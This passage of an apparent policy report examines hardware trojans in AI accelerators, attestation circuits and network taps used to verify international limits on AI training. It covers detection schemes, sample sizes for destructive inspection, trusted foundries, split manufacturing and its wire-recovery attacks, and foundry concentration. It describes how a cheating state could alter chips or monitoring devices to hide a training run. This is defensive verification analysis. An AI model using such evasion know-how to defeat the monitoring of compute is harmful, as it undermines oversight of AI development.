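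TPAD makes that difficult by choosing the summary at random and hiding part of it. Some of the checking circuitry runs through programmable switches, and the foundry does not know their settings when it makes the chip. The alarm signal is also encoded, since a single wire meaning "no error" would be easy to fake. Chips that send data to each other also attach check bits so that the receiving chip can check the data.

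The detection rate depends on how much chip area the designer gives to checking. The scheme detects 87.5% of random errors with three check bits and 99.6% with eight. On a simple processor, it increased the chip's area by 114% to 165% and its power use by 34% to 61%, with almost no loss of speed. Specialised circuits need much less extra area. A circuit for Fourier transforms, which are common in signal processing, needed 7.4% more area and detected 99% of the alterations to its logic. A data compression chip detected 99.998%. Wu and colleagues report no false alarms.

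In these tests, they imitated a trojan's effects instead of building trojans. They flipped stored bits or forced wires to wrong values at random moments, on manufactured test chips and in simulations. This is a fair test against an attacker who makes changes without understanding the design. Wu and colleagues estimate separately that the hidden switches would prevent between 96.2% and 99.98% of attacks by someone who does understand it.

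TPAD's overhead looks more tolerable for AI hardware than for the processor. Most of an accelerator does regular arithmetic, so it is more like the Fourier transform circuit than a general processor. The attestation circuit is closer to a processor, but it is small enough that doubling its size might be acceptable. A trojan that made this circuit report wrong measurements would have to produce a wrong value somewhere, which is the kind of change TPAD checks for.

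TPAD does not detect trojans that leak keys or other information without changing any value, through a hidden radio or through power consumption, so it would not have caught the ones on the Tallinn chip.

An attacker could also try to bypass the checkers by feeding them old, valid data while the main circuit does something else. Wu and colleagues calculate that this would take at least 396 extra transistors on their processor, and they expect inspectors to find an addition of that size with X-rays or infrared light. But they acknowledge that an attacker could fit the transistors into the space of filler cells without increasing the circuit's area. If the electrical contacts were also smaller than about 30 nm, the transistors would be hard to find with ordinary imaging. Wu and colleagues suggest using filler cells that reflect infrared light brightly, so that an inspector can see where one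 is missing.

The scheme assumes that the initial design description and the final system assembly are honest, and that whoever receives the alarm will act on it. Under an AI agreement, a Prover who had arranged the trojan would ignore the alarm, so it would have to reach the Verifier by a route that the Prover could not alter.

### How many chips to examine, and which ones

Delayering destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a share f of a large number of chips carries the trojan and inspectors choose n at random, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − f)^n, so the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the chips are altered, that chance is 63% for a sample of 100 and 95% for a sample of 300.

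These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only 90% of them, a sample of 300 chips still gives a 93% chance of finding at least one. Occasional misses therefore make little difference if they are independent. For example, a speck of dust on one chip will probably not cover the same spot on the next. But a trojan made from lookalike cells is equally invisible on every chip that has it, so a larger sample would not help.

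For a large fleet, the total number of chips hardly matters. A sample of 300 gives the same 95% chance with 100,000 chips as with 4 million. Destroying 300 chips would cost $9 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues assumed for an H100. The share of altered chips matters much more. If it is 0.1%, 300 chips give only a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 chips and $90 million.

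A foundry has a reason to alter only a small share of the chips in a batch, because inspectors are then less likely to find one. Ashok and colleagues point out that it could make a second set of masks and use them for only part of a batch, if the trojan were worth more than the masks. They give the example of bank cards, where a small proportion of compromised chips could still be very profitable. Wu and colleagues calculated that, for a 99% chance of finding an altered chip, inspectors must destroy about 8% of a batch if 50 in 100,000 chips are altered, 58% if 5 in 10,000 are, and 99% if only one is.

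A state that wanted to hide a training run that broke a limit on AI training would probably need thousands of altered accelerators, a large enough share for sampling to find. Altered monitoring devices are harder to find because there are fewer devices, and one or two altered ones might be enough to hide a violation. If an agreement relied on 200 network taps and two were altered, inspectors would have to take apart 155 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered tap.

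All of this holds only if the inspectors draw the sample from the right chips. If the foundry or the Prover picks the samples, it will hand over clean ones, and the inspectors will find nothing however many they examine. Sampling at random from the foundry's output is better, but altered chips may be a very small share of that output. Suppose a foundry makes 4 million accelerators, alters 10,000 and sends all of those to one state's data centres, which hold 100,000 accelerators. A random sample of 300 from the factory has a 53% chance of including an altered chip. A random sample of 30 from that state's data centres has a 96% chance, because one chip in ten there is altered.

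Sampling installed chips also catches substitutions made after the factory, and it covers the chips whose attestations the Verifier actually relies on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors check whether a few randomly selected chips match the intended design, which would require access to the layout file. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) would have inspectors select chips at random by their unique identifiers at data centres and storage sites, preferably at short notice, and require the operator to provide access to them. Selecting some chips by rack position as well would be safer, since an altered chip might report another chip's identifier. The inspectors would then need to remove the chips themselves and keep them under seal until they reached the laboratory.

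## Do trusted foundries and split manufacturing keep trojans out?

Neither method reliably keeps trojans out. A trusted foundry is a factory that a government has accredited to make its sensitive chips. Accreditation makes it harder for a foreign power to tamper with those chips, but someone could still bribe or recruit the staff, and accredited US foundries have lagged well behind the processes that AI accelerators need. Split manufacturing means making the transistors in one factory and the upper wiring in another, so the first factory never sees the whole design. This makes it harder to target a trojan at a particular circuit, but researchers have often worked out much of the missing wiring, and nobody appears to sell a mass-produced chip made this way.

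### The Trusted Foundry Program

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then the US deputy defence secretary, issued a strategy for securing the military's chips. The following year the Defense Department and the NSA contracted with IBM, which then had advanced chip factories in New York and Vermont, to make sensitive chips for the whole government. The National Academies' workshop record, *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), describes this history. The government needed the contract for access as well as security, because the military orders too few chips to compete with commercial customers for a foundry's attention.

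Another Pentagon agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, accredits additional suppliers. Since 2012 a department instruction has required military programmes to use accredited suppliers for critical chips custom-made for them. According to the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, accreditation covers design, mask making, packaging and testing as well as the foundry.

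The requirement has two large gaps. It doesn't cover ordinary commercial chips, so an accelerator or network card that the Pentagon bought off the shelf would fall outside it. Brett Hamilton of the Naval Surface Warfare Center told the workshop that commercial chips made up a very high percentage of the chips in modern weapons. NDIA (2023), a defence industry association, pointed out that the requirement also binds the department's own offices and not its contractors, so officials have to write it into each contract.

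In late 2014 IBM announced that it would sell its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company. The sale voided the security clearances of both IBM plants that served the programme, because the clearances depended on who owned the plants. The machines and most of the staff presumably stayed the same. GlobalFoundries promised to keep supplying the government until at least 2018, but officials at the workshop said they had no alternative to the IBM arrangement. Kerry Bernstein of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told the workshop that "the trusted foundry era is over" for advanced chips.

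Nigussie (2023), in *Revisiting Obfuscation Metrics for Trusted Fabrication of Designs*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, estimated that the military's trusted suppliers were at least two generations behind the advanced foundries, which could make the same chip ten times smaller and five times more energy-efficient. Very roughly, an H100 accelerator built with the trusted suppliers' technology would need ten dies of its present size and 3,500 watts instead of 700. An older process would matter much less for a small security chip or the chip in a modest network tap.

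The list of accredited companies had grown to 83 by September 2024, according to Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*, up from 71 in March 2016. Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries* reports that the company's plant in Malta, New York, is now accredited. I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024) reports the same of a former IBM plant that has since changed hands again. SkyWater Technology has extended its accreditation to a packaging operation in Florida, according to Defense and Munitions. A longer list does not necessarily include newer processes. GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7 nm chips in 2018, while its larger rivals went on to 5 nm and below.

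### From trusted factories to measured evidence

Because the Pentagon could not buy the best chips from factories it trusted, it began looking for ways to trust chips from other factories. Around 2020, officials began calling this approach "zero trust": a buyer should assume no factory is safe and ask for evidence about the chip itself. *Data Driven Quantifiable Assurance* (2020), a set of Department of Defense slides, gave the policy its official name.

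NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for custom chips, which determine how much evidence each chip should require. The level depends on how critical the chip is to its system and how much harm would follow if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), subversion at the first level could harm American people, property or interests, but essential defence capabilities would remain available. At the second level, the harm would be serious and could degrade those capabilities. At the third, it would be extremely grave and would interrupt them.

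By the same reasoning, an AI agreement could check network taps more strictly than accelerators, even though taps are cheaper, because one altered tap might hide far more than one altered accelerator.

On 25 August 2026 the NSA published two reports on application-specific chips, which are designed for one purpose. One report gives best practices for the first level of assurance. The other sorts threats into 18 categories, including compromised design software and circuit blocks from other companies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, says that the guidance does not replace the existing trusted-supplier requirements and that the NSA plans two more reports for the higher levels. The US military therefore has both a system that relies on who made the chip and a newer one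 that relies on evidence, but the newer one still lacks guidance for the most critical chips.

The US government is also paying for advanced factories at home. In September 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion under the Secure Enclave programme to expand secure production of advanced chips for government use. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of almost 10% in Intel, partly in return for that money. Intel's newest processes are much closer to the leading edge than those of the older accredited plants, so the lag could shrink considerably for government chips. Being in the United States would not be enough to make a new factory a trusted foundry, since IBM's plants lost their clearances while still there.

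### Insiders at home

Domestic factories have insiders too. Background checks did not stop Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, from spying for Moscow on and off for 22 years. Locating a foundry in the United States would not stop a skilled employee from preparing a trojan, or make lookalike cells any easier to spot.

An accredited foundry may even be easier to target. If it makes a chip only for the Pentagon, altered masks affect only the Pentagon, whereas altered masks at a commercial foundry affect every customer who buys the chip. A foreign intelligence service can also use a public list of accredited suppliers to decide where to recruit.

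Still, accreditation removes the most dangerous attacker, a hostile government with power over the foundry's management. Without that power, a foreign service that recruits one employee in New York has to get the change past colleagues who are not involved, in a country whose counterintelligence officers are looking for such recruits. Accreditation therefore protects better against an organised plot than against one careful insider.

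A trusted foundry scheme also has to cover everyone who handles the design, because a foundry with loyal staff would still print any trojan that a mask maker had added. In 2016 the Pentagon was planning a programme to establish a trusted domestic mask supplier, which suggests that it was not satisfied with the existing one. In an agreement between rival governments, each would also have reason to suspect a foundry that the other had accredited.

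### How split manufacturing works

Split manufacturing is an attempt to use an advanced foundry without trusting it. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a proposal Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made to DARPA around 2006. The method relies on chips being built from the bottom up, with the transistors first and then layers of wiring.

1. The designer completes the layout and chooses a wiring layer at which to divide it.
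2. The advanced foundry receives only the lower part of the layout, with the transistors and the lowest wires. It makes that part and stops.
3. The foundry ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted plant.
4. The trusted plant lines up its masks with the metal already on the wafer and adds the remaining wires.
5. Someone tests and packages the finished chips as usual.

This division makes economic sense because a chip's wires get thicker towards the top, so a trusted plant with older machines can finish a chip whose transistors it could not make. *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, a briefing for IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, showed the advanced foundry using 15 to 25 masks and the trusted plant using 1 to 8 (Polla, 2011).

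However, each via, or vertical connection, from the trusted plant must land on a metal strip that the advanced foundry has already made. The strip must be at least as wide as the via plus a safety margin on both sides. Suppose an older plant can make vias no smaller than 100 nm and needs a margin of 20 nm on each side. The strip must then be at least 140 nm wide, which rules out splitting a modern chip at its lowest wiring layers.

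Dividing the chip at a low wiring layer hides more connections, but it requires a trusted plant nearly as advanced as the untrusted one, which defeats much of the purpose. Dividing it at a high layer is cheap, but the uppermost layers may do little more than distribute power, so hiding them would not hinder an attacker much. Memory blocks commonly use four or five wiring layers, so dividing the chip below that level also means redesigning them. Perez and Pagliarini note that a company that buys a finished block from a supplier may not have the complete layout needed to redesign it.

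### The IARPA programme and its test chips

IARPA launched its Trusted Integrated Chips programme in 2011. In his briefing, Polla described a four-year, three-phase effort to make chips with nearly 100% assurance that they contained no malicious circuitry, starting at 130 nm and moving towards 22 nm. He also wanted designers to use plain, repetitive patterns of transistors, which would reveal little about a chip's purpose and be easier to inspect, though he conceded that they would make the chips worse.

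One team designed a small memory and a digital-to-analogue converter and had them made at 130 nm. GlobalFoundries in Singapore served as the untrusted foundry and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, as the trusted one. The team measured ten of the memory chips. They ran as fast as conventional ones and used 75% of the area and 88% of the power. Perez and Pagliarini point out that these savings came from a better memory design method, which the team had not applied to the conventional chips. The differences between the two kinds of converter were too small to measure reliably.

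Another group made a programmable chip at 65 nm, and *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022) reports successful demonstrations down to 28 nm. Perez and Pagliarini report that in the early demonstrations almost none of the chips had faults and performance fell by about 5%. So split manufacturing works, at least in small runs. These demonstrations did not test security, however, because nobody at the advanced foundry was trying to add a trojan.

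The 130 nm experiment used IBM's Burlington plant, one of two that later went to GlobalFoundries, so its "trusted" and "untrusted" factories ended up with the same owner. Splitting manufacturing between two companies doesn't protect a chip if one company buys the other.

### Guessing the hidden wires

An attacker at the advanced foundry sees the transistors and the broken ends of wires, and has to guess which ends belong together. Ordinary design software makes this easier because it places connected gates close together, since short wires are faster and use less power. The nearest plausible end is therefore often the right one. In 2013 Jeyavijayan Rajendran and colleagues used this to recover 96% of the missing connections on average, though their largest circuit had only about 3,500 gates.

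Later researchers added more clues. The last visible stretch of a wire tends to point towards its destination, a gate can drive only a limited number of others, and some connections would make the chip too slow. Other researchers trained software on finished layouts to recognise likely matches. The table gives results that Perez and Pagliarini collected.

| Method | Gates in the circuit | Missing connections recovered |
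|---|---|---|
| Nearest plausible end, 2013 | 3,513 | 94% |
| Several clues combined, 2018 | 3,513 | 93% |
| Several clues combined, 2018 | 94,249 | 17% |
| Nearby gates and wires, 2016 | About 847,000 | 5.5% at best |
| Machine learning, 2018 | About 847,000 | 2% to 3% |
| Logic solver with a working chip, 2019 | 94,249 | A circuit that behaves identically |

For most methods the success rate falls steeply as the circuit grows, because each broken end has more possible partners. The rows are not strictly comparable, since the researchers split the circuits at different layers and made different assumptions about the attacker. *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2020) raised the success rate over the best earlier method by 21% for a split at the lowest wiring layer and by 12% at the third, in less than 1% of the time. Machine learning has improved much since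 then, so an attacker today would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest.

An attacker may not need a high rate, because leaking a signing key requires finding only a few wires, and a trojan that only reads signals could be connected to several candidates. In the 2016 study, the best method for narrowing the search included the correct match among its candidates 82% of the time, although it rarely identified which one was correct. Researchers disagree about how useful a partly recovered circuit is. Perez and Pagliarini suggest that if a chip repeats the same block many times, recovering one copy might reveal the rest.

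The last row of the table is the most worrying for an AI agreement. The attacker feeds inputs to a finished chip and records the outputs, and software rules out every wiring that would have given different results. In 2019 researchers used this method to recover working equivalents of every circuit they tried. Perez and Pagliarini think it has limited use because military and space chips are not for sale. But a cheating Prover would have thousands of AI accelerators, which are for sale.

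The solver would have difficulty with a whole accelerator, which is far larger than any test circuit, or with a block whose inputs and outputs the attacker cannot reach from outside. But the owner of a finished chip could delayer it and photograph the upper wiring, and the foundry could then alter later batches. For a product on general sale, the wiring probably stays secret only for the first months of production, unless the designer changes it from batch to batch.

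### What hiding the wires costs

Designers can make the guessing harder by placing connected gates further apart, moving more wires above the dividing line, or making the gates look alike, but the results vary widely. In the 2013 study, swapping 49 pairs of connection points on the largest circuit reduced the attacker's success only from 94% to 91%. In 2018 another team moved selected wires into the upper layers of the same circuit and cut the recovery rate from about 98% to zero, but this increased area by 17% and power by 9%.

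Stronger guarantees have added more overhead. One team required every gate in a small circuit to be indistinguishable from at least 47 others, which increased total wire length by 477%. Another adjusted the size and spacing of gates so that an adder circuit revealed less. In simulation, the adder took up 55% more area and ran 14% slower. Overheads like these might be acceptable for an attestation circuit, but hardly for a whole accelerator.

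Nobody has published reliable figures for the yield of split-manufactured chips, the share that work, in volume production. Perez and Pagliarini say yield is impossible to measure without mass production. *LLE*, a 2023 paper on a competing technique, says yield suffers because the two factories' layers are hard to align. Small test runs have had almost no faults, which suggests the method is feasible but gives little indication of what a million chips would cost to make.

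*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* describes a cheaper approach. The designer adds gates that scramble the circuit unless each one receives the right constant signal, a 0 or a 1. The advanced foundry makes the gates, and the trusted plant's wiring supplies the signals. The paper includes a proof that the foundry's layers alone don't reveal the signals, and reports only marginal overhead. The signals could also come from the chip's package or circuit board, but this version assumes an honest owner, because anyone holding the finished product could trace the signals. A trusted packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million, whereas the wiring plants the paper lists cost $1.3 billion or more. The paper also acknowledges that a foundry could alter its masks to disable the scrambling gates.

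Other researchers propose dividing the chip somewhere other than between its wiring layers. Williams and colleagues describe hiding the connections between chiplets in the interposer beneath them, so the foundries making the chiplets cannot see how they fit together. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) covers having different foundries make the layers of a stacked chip. *Propelling Innovation to Defeat Data-Leakage Hardware Trojans* (2024) proposes a small trusted part that mixes random bits into the data before the untrusted part processes it. A trojan in the untrusted part could then leak only scrambled data. This would be useful against key-stealing trojans like those on the Tallinn chip, but it would not stop a trojan from producing wrong results.

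Split manufacturing seems never to have been used in a high-volume product. In 2020 Perez and Pagliarini wrote that it had no place in the supply chain, and that foundries rarely cooperate with their competitors. An alliance between IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries might have helped, but it had already collapsed. Perez wrote in his 2023 thesis that such techniques were still unsuitable for large-scale production, but Nigussie, writing for the Army the same year, treated split manufacturing as the way to give the military access to the most advanced processes. Companies now package dies from different factories together, but for cost and performance, and they generally give each factory the full design of the die it makes.

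### Where to aim, and what needs no aim

Split manufacturing hides how the parts of a chip connect. This helps against trojans that must do something specific, such as falsify attestations, because much of what the attacker needs to know would be in the upper wiring.

The advanced foundry still makes every transistor, and some circuits are recognisable without their wiring. Perez and Pagliarini say that an attacker can easily identify a memory by its regular pattern, and Nigussie notes that an unusual number of one type of gate can reveal an encryption circuit. An attacker who wants to steal a key might therefore find the relevant part of the chip from the lower layers alone. If the nearby wires are also in those layers, the trojan can connect to them before the wafer leaves the foundry.

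Crude changes need even less knowledge. A foundry could weaken transistors across the whole chip so that it fails early, or add a circuit that shuts off its power on a signal. Such sabotage is a danger to a missile but would be of little use for hiding a training run, and a Verifier would investigate if all its network taps failed on the same day. The trojans that split manufacturing fails to stop are therefore mostly those least useful to a cheating Prover, with the important exception of trojans that steal keys.

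The protection also depends on the designer keeping the full design secret. Perez and Pagliarini say that a stolen netlist, the list of gates and connections, removes the protection entirely. That is a serious weakness for AI chips, given the reported thefts from their leading designers.

### Comparing what the defences cover

Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) offer a useful way to compare defences in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, which comes from work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They divide the insertion of a trojan into three tasks: finding room for the extra gates, reaching the wire to be attacked, and connecting the pieces. Their software measures the size of the empty spaces in a finished layout, how far other wires block access to each sensitive wire, and how long the connecting wires would have to be. It then counts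 the combinations of empty space and sensitive wire that would suit a particular trojan, and the ideal count is zero.

They tested four published trojans, which needed between two and 187 added gates. They made 60 layouts of one processor at 45 nm, varying how tightly they packed it and how fast it had to run. Packing 90% of the area instead of the usual 60 to 70% removed many of the large gaps, but enough remained for an attack. They also tried filling the empty spaces around sensitive circuits with cells that an attacker cannot remove unnoticed. In three designs, including an encryption circuit, this reduced the number of possible attacks but did not eliminate them.

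The defences that worked still left between tens and thousands of ways to insert a trojan, and some defences had no effect. These counts measure an attacker's opportunities, not the likelihood of success, because two possible positions for a trojan may be equally easy to spot. In the later contest on 7 nm layouts, three attackers beat most of the defences, which is good independent evidence that such defences leave room for trojans.

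The framework assumes that the attacker already knows which wires matter. Split manufacturing is meant to hide this, so the table adds it as a fourth obstacle. The first two rows draw on results from Trippel and colleagues, who did not score split manufacturing. Its row is an inference from how the technique works.

| Defence | Finding room | Reaching the wire | Connecting the pieces | Knowing which wire to attack |
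|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing the whole layout tightly | Harder, but gaps remain | Little effect | Somewhat harder | No effect |
| Filling gaps near sensitive circuits | Harder nearby | Little effect | Harder, since the remaining gaps are far away | No effect |
| Split manufacturing | No effect | Harder if the wire is in the upper layers | Harder over long distances | Harder until the attacker infers the wiring or opens a finished chip |

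The table omits trusted foundries because they make none of these tasks harder. An insider there has the whole layout and all the wiring layers. Accreditation changes who has the opportunity to attempt the tasks.

The table suggests combining split manufacturing with filling the gaps near the attestation circuit, which nobody seems to have tested. With the gaps filled, an attacker has to put the trojan further away and connect it to the circuit with a long wire. Long wires normally use the upper layers, which the advanced foundry does not make if the chip is split. An attacker at that foundry would have to squeeze the wire through the crowded lower layers, where it would be slower and easier for an inspector to notice. This protection would still work if the design were stolen, because it relies on a lack of space rather than on secrecy.

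It would not stop a foundry from replacing existing cells, which needs no extra room and no new wires. Trippel and colleagues excluded such trojans because they knew of none in 2019 that was both stealthy and controllable. The 2026 demonstration with lookalike cells comes closer but has no trigger. Banning the lookalikes and delayering a sample remain the best protection against that kind of change.

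## Which factories make AI accelerators, attestation circuits and monitoring devices?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI accelerators designed in the United States. It also makes server processors, fast network chips and programmable chips, which are the parts most likely to be used in a network tap. An attestation circuit inside an accelerator always comes from the same factory as the accelerator, because the two share a die. Cameras, power sensors and simple security chips can use older processes that factories in many countries offer, so they need not come from the same factory as the accelerator. Huawei's accelerators appear to come mainly from a Chinese foundry.

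### How dominant is TSMC?

Published estimates of TSMC's market share run from 40% to about 90% because they cover different markets. The market research firm TrendForce gives 72.5% of foundry revenue for the second quarter of 2026 (*Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026). TSMC's annual report for 2025 gives 40%, but of a much wider market that includes packaging, testing, mask making and companies that make their own chips. The notes to a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It give around 90% for the main processors in AI chips.

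The 90% figure is the relevant one for accelerators. Even 72.5% is probably misleading for a camera or a power sensor, because a share of revenue gives an expensive accelerator wafer far more weight than a cheap sensor wafer. The smaller foundries matter more for those parts.

| Foundry | Home | Share of foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Orders for AI data centres that TrendForce mentions |
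|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% | AI accelerators |
| Samsung | South Korea | 5.9% | Base dies for the memory stacks beside accelerators |
| SMIC | China | 5.4% | Server networking chips and AI support chips |
| UMC | Taiwan | 3.9% | Programmable chips for servers |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 3.2% | Power chips and parts for optical links |

The draft treaty treats this concentration as an advantage, because inspectors would have few plants to watch. According to its notes, most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also says concentration makes hardware rules feasible, but warns that it is declining. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If he is right about the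 decline, these mechanisms may arrive when the industry is harder to regulate but also less exposed to a single corrupt foundry.

### Who makes what

The table below covers the main components of an AI data centre and of the devices that might monitor it. A question mark means the answer was not clear from the company filings and market research used for the table. It may still be public, and suppliers could certainly provide it.

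| Component | Designer | Foundry | Process | Packager | Country of manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's main accelerators | NVIDIA | TSMC | Mostly the 5 nm family | TSMC (CoWoS) | Taiwan, with some wafers from the United States |
| NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU accelerator | NVIDIA | Samsung | ? | ? | ? |
| Other leading US accelerators | AMD, Google | TSMC | 5 nm family or 3 nm | ? | Taiwan, perhaps partly the United States |
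| Huawei's accelerators | Huawei | SMIC, by most accounts | About 7 nm, by most accounts | ? | China, by most accounts |
| Intel server processors | Intel | Intel | Intel's own | ? | ? |
| AMD server processors | AMD | TSMC | 7 nm or newer | ? | Taiwan, perhaps partly the United States |
| Separate security chips | Microchip, Infineon and others | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Baseboard management controllers | ASPEED and others | ? | ? | ? | ? |
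| Fast network switch and adapter chips | NVIDIA, Broadcom, Marvell and others | TSMC for many | 7 nm or newer at TSMC | ? | Taiwan for many, ? for the rest |
| Programmable chips | AMD, Altera and others | TSMC, UMC | 7 nm or newer at TSMC, ? at UMC | ? | Taiwan for many, ? for the rest |
| Image sensors | Sony and others | Sony for its own, TSMC for some others | ? | ? | Japan for Sony's, ? for the rest |
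| Power-measurement chips | Texas Instruments and others | Texas Instruments for many of its own, ? for the rest | ? | ? | United States and elsewhere |

Even the accelerator rows are partly inferred. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* names TSMC and Samsung as foundries it uses but doesn't state which company makes which chip. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) reports that Samsung won the order for the Groq 3 LPU, which makes that chip the clearest exception to TSMC's dominance in making American accelerators.

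Huawei does not name its foundry, but most analysts say it is SMIC, China's largest. In October 2024, Reuters reported that a teardown of one of Huawei's accelerators had found a die made by TSMC, although TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. In an agreement between the United States and China, the two sides' newer accelerators would probably come from different foundries, but checking whether this is true of the older ones would require opening some.

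For a Verifier, the most troubling uncertainties are about which factories make security chips and management controllers. A separate security chip may hold the key that signs attestations, and a management controller can often read a server's memory. Both are small and cheap, so a buyer may never ask who made them.

### Where sharing a factory is hard to avoid

An attestation circuit inside an accelerator is made from the same masks as the accelerator, no matter who designed the circuit. Ansari describes a proposal for stronger on-chip checks that would add 10,000 small security blocks across an accelerator. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The number of blocks would provide redundancy against someone who attacks the finished chip, but the foundry would make all 10,000 and could alter every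 one.

The guarantee processor, a separate chip that would sit with the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure, could in principle come from another foundry. Its proponents recommend basing it on OpenTitan or Caliptra, published designs for security circuits. A published design helps outsiders check the blueprint, but it doesn't determine which factory makes the chip. Few factories may be suitable, because the processor would have to handle all the traffic into and out of the accelerator. Ansari calls the effect on performance an open engineering question. If the processor needed a leading-edge process, TSMC would probably make it too.

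Network taps have the same problem. TSMC lists AI accelerators, server processors, programmable chips and high-speed networking chips among the products that customers have launched on its advanced processes. A tap between servers has to keep up with fast links, so its designer would probably use a fast programmable chip or networking chip. That chip need not come from TSMC, but TSMC makes many of the best ones.

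An accelerator and the device that monitors it may also have the same designer. NVIDIA designs accelerators, server processors, network adapters and switch chips, and sells them together as complete systems. If network cards did some of the checking, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, the accelerator and the card checking it could have the same designer and quite possibly the same foundry.

Chips made by the same company may come from different factories. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, using 305 technologies, at nine plants in Taiwan and five abroad. An employee who could tamper with accelerators at one plant might have no access to a sensor made at another. The company's management has access to every plant, and a government that controlled the management might too.

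A few companies other than TSMC manufacture at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, though these were laptop and phone chips. Intel already makes its own server processors, so a machine that combines them with NVIDIA accelerators has attestation circuits from two factories. However, Intel also runs the service that vouches for its processors' attestations, according to *ZTEE*, an essay from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots. A buyer who leaves TSMC for Intel therefore has fewer companies to trust but must trust Intel with much more, because it is the designer, the manufacturer and the attestation service.

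Advanced packaging is at least as concentrated as fabrication. CoWoS, the TSMC method that NVIDIA uses, sets dies side by side on an interposer. Makers measure these packages in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. According to Zhang (张雅琦), in *台积电法说会*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the company's October 2026 earnings call that it was mass-producing five-reticle packages and that he believed nobody else could. He was talking to investors, so some salesmanship is likely, but a customer with a design that size would still have few alternatives.

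Network switches may soon share TSMC's packaging plants, as well as its foundries, with accelerators. TSMC is developing a form of CoWoS for the fastest switches that would put the optical connections in the same package as the switch chip.

### Where it is a choice

Cameras, power sensors and chips that only hold keys do not need a leading-edge process. Sony, the largest maker of image sensors, runs its own factories in Japan, and Texas Instruments makes many of its own analogue chips in the United States. Chips that measure electricity are closely related to power chips, which regulate it. TrendForce reports growing orders for power chips at GlobalFoundries and at VIS in Taiwan, and stable orders at Hua Hong in China.

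A careless buyer could still end up with TSMC parts. The company makes image sensors for other firms, and it makes power chips on processes from 40 nm to 180 nm, including one for the 48-volt supplies in AI servers. Buying chips made in another country would not necessarily help, because TSMC is expanding its older processes abroad too. Its plant in Japan is to offer processes from 40 nm down to 3 nm, and one under construction in Germany will make 28 to 12 nm chips.

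In principle, security chips have the widest choice of factories. To make a chip, a designer needs the foundry's process design kit, a set of files that includes the standard cells for that process. Foundries normally keep these kits secret. Flashbots notes that the most advanced open kit is for SkyWater's 130 nm process, and estimates that making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much and make it five to ten times worse in power or speed. Those drawbacks would make a network tap impractical, but they would probably be acceptable for a chip that only signs a short report now and then, and its large features would be easier to inspect.

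Limited factory capacity may be an obstacle. Many older factories use 8-inch wafers, and Zeng expects global 8-inch capacity to fall by about 3% in 2026 as TSMC and Samsung cut back. Strong demand for server power chips has let some foundries raise prices by up to 10%. The price would hardly matter to a Verifier that needed a few thousand sensors, but getting a busy foundry to accept such a small order could be harder, as the Pentagon has found with its own chips.

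### Suppliers that stay when the foundry changes

Moving a chip to another foundry changes who prints it, but several other companies with some influence over the chip may stay the same.

| Supplier | Main companies | After a change of foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Mask shop | TSMC makes its own; independent firms such as Photronics serve many older factories | A new one at the leading edge, perhaps the same one at older processes |
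| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence | Almost always the same |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Synopsys, Cadence, Rambus and SiFive, among others | Usually the same |
| Accelerator memory | SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung | The same |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC, Amkor and others | Possibly the same |
| Lithography machines for the newest processes | ASML | The same |

Among shared suppliers, ASML poses the smallest trojan risk, because its machines print whatever pattern is on the mask and would be a clumsy way to add a trojan to a particular circuit. Dependence on ASML is mainly a supply risk. Design software and licensed circuit blocks pose a greater trojan risk. For example, a network tap made by UMC and an accelerator made by TSMC might both contain a memory controller from Cadence, and a trojan in that controller would be in both layout files from the start.

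Foundries also supply parts of the design. TSMC says its customers can use circuit blocks developed by the company or offered by its 37 partners in this field, and the catalogue now holds around 93,000 cell libraries and blocks. If a foundry put a trojan into one of its own blocks, comparing the chip with its layout file would not expose it, because the tampering would have happened at the design stage. Doing this widely would be risky for the foundry, because customers simulate the blocks they use and the same trojan would be in many companies' products.

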